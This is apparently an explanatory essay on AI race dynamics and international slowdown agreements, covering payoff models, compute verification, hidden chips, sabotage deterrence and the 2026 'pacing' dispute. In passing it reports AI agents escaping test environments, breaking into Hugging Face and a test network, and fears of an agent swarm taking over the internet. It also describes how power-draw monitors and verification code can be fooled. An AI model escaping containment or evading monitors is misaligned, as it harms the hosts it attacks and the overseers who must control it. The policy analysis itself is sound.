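If racing while the other side paces is worth 3, neither power gains by cheating, but each might still race for fear that the other will. Let *q* be the chance that the other side paces. Pacing is worth 4*q*, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Pacing is better when *q* is above two-thirds, so anything that makes the two sides trust each other more may be enough to get both to pace.

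If racing alone yields 5, no amount of trust makes pacing the better choice. Racing is worth 2 + 3*q*, which is more than the 4*q* from pacing for every possible *q*, so both sides race and get 2 instead of the 4 they would get if both paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty for racing alone can end the dilemma if the expected penalty *F* (the chance of punishment times its size) is greater than 1. Each side still needs some trust, because pacing is better only when *q* is above 2/(1 + *F*). An expected penalty of 2 brings that threshold back to two-thirds, and an expected penalty of 4 lowers it to 40 percent.

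People disagree about which of these games AI competition resembles. *Against racing to AGI* says that those who favor racing see it as a prisoner's dilemma, and argues that they overestimate the prize and underestimate both the danger and the chance of provoking rivals. If that is right, racing while others hold back is less rewarding than it seems, and reassuring each side that the others will hold back could do much to prevent a race.

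In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more immediate money, but it added to a private risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The experiment and an accompanying model suggest that an opponent's actions and the fear of falling behind, as well as a taste for risk, can lead people to choose unsafe development.

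No payoff of this kind would satisfy an actor that wants to race for the sake of racing, such as a civilization with locust-like values, though its rivals could still try to stop it.

### Why more teams, more enmity and more knowledge can raise the risk

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a race in which teams can get ahead by skimping on safety.

1. Each of *n* teams has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. A high *μ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
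2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1.
3. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI.
4. With probability *s* the AI works, which is worth 1 to the winner. Otherwise there is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone.
5. If a rival succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

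Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by about *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, the team chooses full safety.

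If all the teams know one another's skill, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, the enmity between teams. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses 30 percent safety, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. If enmity is only 0.5, the same lead allows 60 percent safety.

With *μ* set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

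| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. At *μ* = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and just over 1 percent with five, because only unskilled teams take risks and they rarely win when there are more teams.

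Lower enmity always makes the race safer. This matters for the selection argument because a team that is sure its rivals' values are worthless has an *e* near 1, while a team that doubts its own values has reason to mind a rival's victory less. Doubt would then make a race safer even without an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity further through joint projects, shared discoveries and common aims.

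In the model, weak teams take more risks when they know they are weak, and so do leaders when they can see a rival close behind. The transparency that most agreements require could therefore increase risk-taking if it reveals skill. Ideally, an inspector would show each side that the other is keeping the rules without showing who is ahead. The model gives teams no way to bargain or punish cheating, so it describes what an agreement has to prevent, and its percentages are not forecasts.

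### Pledges, shared gains and deposits

The least demanding way to hold an agreement together is a conditional pledge, a promise to pace for as long as the other side does. If racing alone yields only 3, such a pledge may be enough, because it removes most of the fear of pacing alone.

If racing alone yields 5, a pledge works only when the competition is likely enough to continue. Suppose each side will race forever once the other has raced. A side that cheats gets 5 once and then 2 in each later round, while a side that keeps the pledge gets 4 in every round. Keeping it is better if the chance of another round is always above one-third. The pledge is useless if a single round of racing could bring a decisive strategic advantage, because the other side could not retaliate in later rounds.

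Sharing the gains reduces the temptation to race. If a side that races alone must hand over 2 of its payoff of 5, it ends up with 3, and the side that paces ends up with 2. Pacing is then at least as good as racing, whatever the other side does.

Great wealth could make people more willing to share. Assadi points out that people generally value each extra dollar less as they get richer. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, an even chance of becoming 100 times richer or staying the same is worth only as much as a guaranteed tenfold gain. A country with these preferences would give up much of the potential gain for safety. But this describes present human psychology, and it may not apply to someone who wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with a favorite thing. Sharing also faces the commitment problem, since a winner too strong to challenge can keep everything.

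A deposit deals with part of that problem by collecting the penalty in advance, so nobody has to persuade a guilty country to pay a fine. Assadi describes a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries joining an environmental treaty put large sums in escrow with a third party, which would keep a country's money if it cheated.

The deposit has to be worth more than the gain from cheating divided by the chance of detection. If racing alone would bring a country an extra $5 trillion, and inspectors had a 25 percent chance of catching it, the deposit would have to exceed $20 trillion, more than half of what the United States produces in a year. The holder must also be out of both sides' reach, even after one of them has become much stronger. Cryptographic escrow, in which software holds the money, might one day remove the need for a trusted bank, though Assadi says people now use it mostly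 for ransomware and other crimes. Someone would still have to report to the software whether a country had cheated.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

Penalties and pledges both depend on detection. Inspectors could visit data centers now, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as the most straightforward form of verification. But visits take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring.

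Politics can also prevent inspections. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, observes that governments have tended not to demand special inspections when a great power backs the suspected cheat. It proposes a monitoring network that would trigger inspections automatically when it detected unusual computing activity, so that no state would have to make the accusation.

Researchers are trying to supplement inspectors with machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks on anyone using thousands of AI chips for months. Security features inside the chips could record what the chips do. Outside devices could copy the data passing between chips or measure their power use. The other three layers are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. If each layer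 had an independent 50 percent chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it about 98 percent of the time. A weakness shared by several layers would lower that figure.

The human layers of verification could be ready soonest, but their effectiveness depends on how many people are involved in the cheating and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

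*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) reports some progress. Kimpson clipped a sensor to an AI chip's power supply, recorded the current during permitted work, and had a monitor flag anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours. But if the operator contaminates the original recordings, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of failure. Kimpson used a small model on one chip and did not test an operator who kept adjusting its methods to beat the detector.

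Nobody has yet shown that such tools work across a whole industry. In July 2025 an Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that with serious effort states could verify compliance with rules for data centers within a few years. It rated the prospects much lower for AI inside mobile devices such as weapons. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, posted on December 1, 2026, a blogger who writes as David (in Somerville) concluded that the technical tools were still not ready. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean switching data centers off and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centers run permitted work, so states would give up less by joining an agreement.

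### Chips that nobody has declared

Monitoring AI chips only works if inspectors know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the task into three parts: preventing misuse of monitored chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They think the first two are manageable. A few companies make almost all advanced AI chips, so inspectors can watch the factories, and as a last resort they can cut the power to a monitored site.

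Hidden chips are harder to deal with. The table uses the H100, a common AI chip, as its unit.

| Size of site | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | About 10 megawatts of power use and a large cooling plant, which satellites can usually detect |
| 1,000 H100s | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 H100s | A 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning equipment |

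These descriptions assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They estimate that roughly a million of the world's 20 million advanced chips may have no traceable owner. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) quotes an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

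How much a secret site matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above a fixed number of calculations, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27. If each H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would exceed the strictest limit in about three days and the loosest in almost eight years.

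Better methods keep reducing the computing that a given level of ability requires. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At a factor of 10, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 1,000 in two years and would be hard to find by satellite.

Barnett classes both continued algorithmic progress and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. A developer may need 10,000 chips or more to train such a model but only a few to run it, and other states can't be sure that no copies remain. Governments that want to be able to restrain AI later may therefore have to act before they know whether restraint will be necessary. Barnett recommends measures that cost relatively little now, for the same reason advocates of option preservation want to avoid other irreversible steps.

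More capable AI could also weaken the checks. A 2025 report by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warns that it may be very difficult to build verification that can withstand a highly capable AI adversary. After the hacking tests of December 2026, this seems like a near-term concern.

### Machines that rivals build together

Rivals might trust a machine they had designed together instead of trusting each other. Assadi discusses Bostrom and Shulman's idea of "treaty bots", which would enforce an agreement by themselves. Once the bots were running, neither side could easily break the agreement. The plan works only if neither side can secretly subvert the machine while helping to build it.

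The 2015 Underhanded C Contest tested something very close to this. Each year, the contest invites programmers to write code that looks innocent but does something harmful, preferably in a way that could pass for an honest mistake. That year the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, helped set the problem.

Contestants in a programming contest were given a scenario in which two countries have agreed to dismantle nuclear warheads. Inspectors may not see a warhead's secret measurements, so a program compares them with those of a real warhead and outputs only yes or no. The contestants had to write this program so that it worked in normal use but let the host country pass off fakes as warheads.

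The organizer, Scott Craver, received more than 40 entries. In *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (2016), he explains that about a third of them used the same trick of making certain inputs produce an undefined number. Any comparison with an undefined number comes out as false, and the programs treated "false" as a match. In another entry, a single missing letter turned a check for infinite values into an unrelated trigonometric function.

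Linus Åkesson of Sweden won with 66 lines of code, published in *Faking Fissile Material* (Åkesson 2016). The host could arrange conditions that changed how many bytes of data the program analyzed, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass. Craver called the code "completely innocent, simple, short and readable", according to NTI's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*. A country using such a program could take credit for disarming while keeping its warheads.

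The contest shows that a skilled programmer can hide a serious flaw in a page or two of code, and an AI system that enforced a treaty would contain far more code. It doesn't show how often real inspectors would miss such a flaw. They could choose equipment at random, buy it without saying what it was for, or take it apart. The AI researcher Lennart Heim told Assadi that the winning trick might have failed in a language that allows mathematical proofs about what a program does. But Heim added that people can misunderstand what they have proved.

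Some writers expect future AIs to solve this by showing each other their code and rewriting themselves so that they can't break a promise. Assadi is doubtful, because today's systems are huge networks of numbers that may be no easier to read than a brain. Technology could also end up helping deceivers more than inspectors.

### Stopping those who refuse

Detection alone does not stop anyone. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) makes this point about chip exports, which it describes as a useful place to test methods for a later AI agreement.

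Christiano says that if a small group refuses to cooperate, the majority can simply stop it. How hard this is depends on the group's size and on how strong defense is. If each dollar the majority spends cancels one of the refusers' dollars, and the refusers hold 1 percent of the world's resources, the majority can overpower them by spending about 1 percent of its own. If the refusers hold 30 percent, the majority has to spend 43 percent of its own. And if it takes three dollars to overcome one dollar of defense, a majority holding the remaining 70 percent can't overpower them at all.

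Barnett thinks other states could manage a few holdouts through diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force, but not if those holdouts already had large numbers of untracked chips.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposes a form of enforcement that needs no treaty, called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, starting with covert interference or cyberattacks and going as far as bombing data centers. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter every state from trying. The three argue that the leading powers are already in roughly this position and should make it more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation and building data centers away from cities.

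In the prisoner's dilemma above, even a fairly unreliable threat of sabotage could deter a government from racing alone. Suppose successful sabotage cuts a lone racer's payoff from 5 to 2. Racing alone is then worse than mutual pacing if sabotage has more than a one-in-three chance of success. But a government that is completely sure of its values might value racing alone at 100. Deterring it would require about a 98 percent chance of success. Sabotage therefore deters ordinary competitors much more easily than it deters those who are sure of their values, who worry cautious people most.

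The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected in 2025 that states cannot see clearly enough what their rivals are doing. They tend to judge progress from chips and data centers, so they might miss a breakthrough in methods or attack a project that was no threat. Even if the chance of a mistaken attack were only 5 percent a year, the chance of at least one in a decade would be about 40 percent.

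Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison between sabotage and nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which is usually unmistakable, while a state that relies on sabotage has to strike first, against a project that has not yet harmed anyone. Its victim may respond with war. Developers could also make sabotage harder by spreading their work across many sites or putting it underground.

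These objections are strongest if sabotage is meant to replace an agreement. If it were a threat to enforce one, it would have a clearer trigger, such as a refusal to admit inspectors. It would still be dangerous, and it would become less effective as dangerous systems came to need less computing power.

### When restraint becomes the danger

An authority that could stop every dangerous competitor could also stop many other things. Carlsmith considers controls such as limits on settling space, on having children, on new technology and on military power. He compares whoever enforces them to Cronus, who ate his own children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him.

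Carlsmith thinks people too often imagine the best possible version of such an authority. The real one might be totalitarian, or just incompetent. Like an old guild or monopoly, it might keep newcomers out long after the original danger had passed, and growth, discovery and experiment could end. It might also fail at its main task, because selection happens inside organizations as well as between them, and the officials who rose might be those who most wanted power.

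Hanson worried that a small group could keep a long reflection going forever by blocking its end. One way to limit this danger is to have the rules expire unless people renew them. A small group could then block only the renewal, which would let the rules lapse.

An expiry date can weaken the agreement before that date arrives, though. Suppose each side does better in any single round by racing, the only penalty for cheating is that the other side will race too, and both know the agreement will end for good after ten rounds. In the tenth round neither has any future cooperation to protect, so both race. Knowing this, neither has a reason to hold back in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An agreement that both sides expect to renew avoids this problem, as does a separate penalty large enough to deter cheating in every round.

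Divided control is another safeguard. Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any enforcement action, especially if the devices that monitor chips can also switch them off. Suppose any three of five governments can order a shutdown. If each government independently has a 10 percent chance of supporting an abusive shutdown and a 70 percent chance of supporting a justified one, abusive shutdowns would go ahead less than 1 percent of the time and justified ones 84 percent of the time. Requiring all five to agree would almost rule out abuse, but justified shutdowns would go ahead only 17 percent of the time, and a government that broke the rules could veto its own punishment.

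Baker and colleagues would also limit monitoring to very large uses of computing power, so most people and companies would not be monitored. Algorithmic progress makes that limit hard to keep. If the computing power needed for a dangerous system fell tenfold each year, rules that now apply to sites with 10,000 chips would have to cover individual machines within four years.

Governments could instead slow the research itself. Barnett discusses tracking AI researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work, and expects that holding AI back for more than a few months would require some restrictions on research. A short pause might therefore need only inspectors in a few hundred buildings, but a long one could require governments to control what scientists study.

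## The 2026 dispute over slowing AI

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

Over the summer, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI paused its most advanced training after an escape by an unreleased model, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. On September 12 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He was also worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development.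 He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance. Some of this would need government support, because the law may not let competitors coordinate in this way.
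3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Under a slowdown, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers by studying them. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

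Although Anthropic's CEO has doubts about how fast to build AI, he has few about who should lead. He wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger", in a passage quoted in The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). He therefore asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of data centers abroad.

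Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon endorsed the essay, and Axios reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed its call. Agreeing on details was harder. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A signatory that slowed down would therefore still face some of its strongest competitors, and the text would not stop other signatories from racing.

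### What Amodei proposed in November

On November 30 Amodei outlined a possible American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Under his proposal, companies would have to assess a model's risks before using it internally and before selling it. They would also have to let in outside evaluators, and the government could block a training run.

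The law would also bar companies from using a much stronger model to help build the next one for perhaps 60 to 90 days after training it. Finally, an agency would hold back models that reached certain levels of capability without safety measures to match. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) explains that Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power companies use for research, but now prefers this approach because it rewards them for making models safer.

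The progress a company loses during a waiting period depends on how much each new model helps with research. If a new model speeds up the company's research by 10 percent, a 75-day wait loses it 7.5 days' worth of progress at its old pace. If the model doubles the speed of research, the same wait loses it 75 days' worth. The rule therefore slows a company more as AI adds more to research, which is when Amodei most wants a brake and when a company would lose most by following the rule alone.

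On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Parekh points out that they name no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement.

Anthropic's own strategy is to compete while holding back. Amodei calls it a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company adopts careful practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who wants much more caution, thinks this is a bad tradeoff. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence and that its safety standards are still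 far too low.

### The objections from Washington and Beijing

The main objection in Washington was that the United States would lose its lead. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium on AI would mean losing the competitive edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought companies should be accountable for what they create, but said it was important to stay ahead. The journalist Elliot Leavy raised the same objection in the title of *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026). Johnson's objection applies to a moratorium, which Amodei also opposes, but a slowdown could still give away part of the lead.

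David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. It is a fair question, and Anthropic's behavior partly answers it. When Amodei recommended that everyone wait 60 to 90 days, he announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days on its own. He calls this an experiment and says the period may grow. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. If that is right, a company can exercise some restraint alone but wants a law before it accepts the rest.

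Sacks also suspects the companies' motives. Axios reports that he called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the firms they are supposed to control. He objected to a proposal to apply safety rules to models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he thinks this threshold would burden smaller developers, because leading models use about 100 times as many calculations.

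Anthropic's figures suggest that the gap is often much smaller. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said on December 4 that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. That weakens the charge of self-interest, although a large company can still afford compliance more easily than a small one.

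China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). An editorial in the state-backed Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, 2026, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*). Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, pointed out that Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation but wants to hold China back in the meantime.

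Other Chinese commentators saw no real difference between Amodei and his American opponents. The telecom analyst Ma Jihua told the Global Times that "no company will actually slow down" (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). Ma thinks that American companies want others to slow down while they keep going. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, said Americans assume that other countries "will do to them what they would do to others".

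Xiang has identified a problem for the plan, which is an instance of Jervis's security dilemma. Export controls make it safer for the United States to slow down because they hold back its main rival, but they also give that rival a reason to treat the slowdown as an attack.

### Parrack's case that the United States can afford to slow down

Avi Parrack, a researcher at Forethought, compared the danger of losing control of AI with the danger of losing the lead to China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) concludes that the United States can accept the risk of slowing its AI research while it continues to use AI.

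American AI models are only a few months ahead of China's, but the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, an advantage that would take years to erase. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* also describes computing power as the democracies' great strength and attributes their lead partly to export controls.

Companies do not share their chips, so Parrack compares individual laboratories too. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. It can run more experiments and AI researchers at once, but its research does not speed up in proportion, because some steps have to wait for others. Parrack estimates that the American lab's research would be about 1.9 times as fast if both labs had equally capable AI.

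That is roughly the square root of 3.5. If the same rule holds for smaller amounts of computing power, and both labs start by giving research the same share of their chips, the American lab could make large cuts before it fell behind in speed:

| Cut in the American lab's research computing | Research computing, as a multiple of the Chinese lab's | Research speed, as a multiple of the Chinese lab's |
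|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 43% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 71% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 77% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 86% | 0.5 | 0.7 |

In the proposal *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) discuss a 15 percent cap on the share of computing power a company spends on making AI more capable. The company in their example spends 64 percent, so the cap would require a cut of about 77 percent. By the square-root rule, an American lab under this cap would lose a little over a month of its lead each year to a Chinese lab that ignored it. Larsen and Dean estimate that the cap would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year if it began in January 2027. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to agree on something more lasting.

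Parrack expects that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers and soldiers as China. If China put half its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much as China left for everything else. If four American labs each matched China's whole research effort, the ratio would be 14.

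Pacing might also slow development less than it seems to, because accidents cause delays too. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. OpenAI has also had to notify more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents.

### Theft, export controls and better algorithms

Parrack accepts that the lead in models is nearly worthless if China can steal it. A rival could copy the trained model or the methods behind it, or train its own AI on the model's answers. Frontier labs are not on course to keep out a determined state. But theft is a stronger argument against racing than against slowing down. If a rival can copy every advance within three months, the leader stays three months ahead however fast it moves. A thief also needs chips to run a stolen model, so the nine-to-one advantage in chips would survive the theft.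 And a slowdown gives the labs time to improve their security. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which suggests how much there was to do.

A failure of export controls would weaken Parrack's argument more. Suppose China tripled its computing power through smuggling or new domestic factories, while the American total stayed the same. The American advantage would fall from ninefold to threefold, and the leading American lab would have only about 1.2 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese lab. By the square-root rule, its research would be about 8 percent faster instead of 90 percent. It could cut its research computing by only about 14 percent, rather than 71 percent, before the Chinese lab matched its speed.

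The result would be the same among the labs if three equally large Chinese companies pooled their chips and American companies did not. Parrack raises the possibility of such pooling, which the Chinese government could probably arrange more easily than the American government. The United States can therefore slow down without falling behind only as long as its advantage in chips lasts and China's chips are scattered among competing firms.

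Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on December 4 that cast doubt on how much an advantage in chips can guarantee. Better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do, according to his *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Some Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 calculations still advanced the frontier. The 450,000 chips that smugglers are thought to have brought into China could do that many calculations in about a week, if each matched an H100 and they all worked together. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cautions that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more. Still, China has enough chips to train very capable AI once it knows how.

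Parrack's argument is mainly about how many experiments a country can run and how many AI workers it can employ, so it doesn't depend on how large a single training run has to be. Kaplan himself calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But better algorithms can make up for missing hardware. At the rates Barnett cites, a ninefold advantage in chips is worth between six months and two years of algorithmic progress. A country that much better at finding or stealing methods could cancel out the advantage, and border inspections that stop chips wouldn't stop it from getting those methods.

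If Kaplan is right, a slowdown that only capped the size of training runs would miss models that improve through better methods. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November that companies agree on limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan thinks this measure is useful but points out that it doesn't cover the later stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

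### What holding back has cost so far

Ma predicted that no company would really slow down, but at least two have done so to some extent. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it can better block misuse. Dozens of technical staff have already moved from making models more capable to making them safer, and more than 100 others are following.

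At least one of Anthropic's competitors has continued to advance. The day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind said that AI's work on improving itself had contributed to a leap in its Gemini models. It is too early to tell whether Anthropic will lose customers because of its delay. Its shares, which had begun trading earlier in November, were up about 8 percent on the morning of the announcement, but one morning's trading is little evidence of what investors think of restraint.

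OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after the earlier pause in August. It was back at the frontier by the end of the year, when GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network. These pauses are weaker evidence that companies can exercise restraint without falling behind, because OpenAI was dealing with failures in its own systems. But they suggest that a leading company can lose some weeks and remain competitive.

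Sharing information can also put a company at a disadvantage. When Pachocki published OpenAI's internal measurements of its progress, he acknowledged that they would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic responded within weeks by publishing its own measurements. OpenAI's disclosure had led a rival to make a similar one, which is how Amodei hopes his race to the top will work.

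The clearest figure for what a developer gives up through restraint comes from Moonshot, a Chinese company. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up 9.5 points of a possible 57.5-point gain. In early December the model still ranked highest among models with publicly available weights on a general index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

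Moonshot lost little by its choice because it gave up only one skill and kept improving everything else. The safety benefit may also be modest. The model is still good at hacking, and because its weights are public, anyone with enough skill and equipment can try to train the missing knowledge back in.

### How cautious the rivals are

Moonshot's decision also makes it harder to cast the United States as careful and China as reckless. Companies in both countries have shown some restraint and both governments have avoided firm commitments, so the dispute doesn't fit the selection argument neatly. China's foreign ministry called for coordination on AI in September, and the White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither proves that China would slow down if the United States did. Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do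 if China would not.

It is also unclear what being first would bring. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how having a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Factories, energy and allies also matter. If AI became powerful enough to make those irrelevant, Bauschard sees no reason to assume that the country that built it would still be in control. A lead that lasted only a few months would not lock in anyone's values.

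Amodei mostly wants the extra time for research into making AI safe, though he adds that the public needs time to deliberate about how to use it. He does not propose leaving open whether democracies or authoritarian states should lead. If China overtook the United States after a slowdown, that would show a disadvantage of developing AI slowly, which a government can do without doubting its values.
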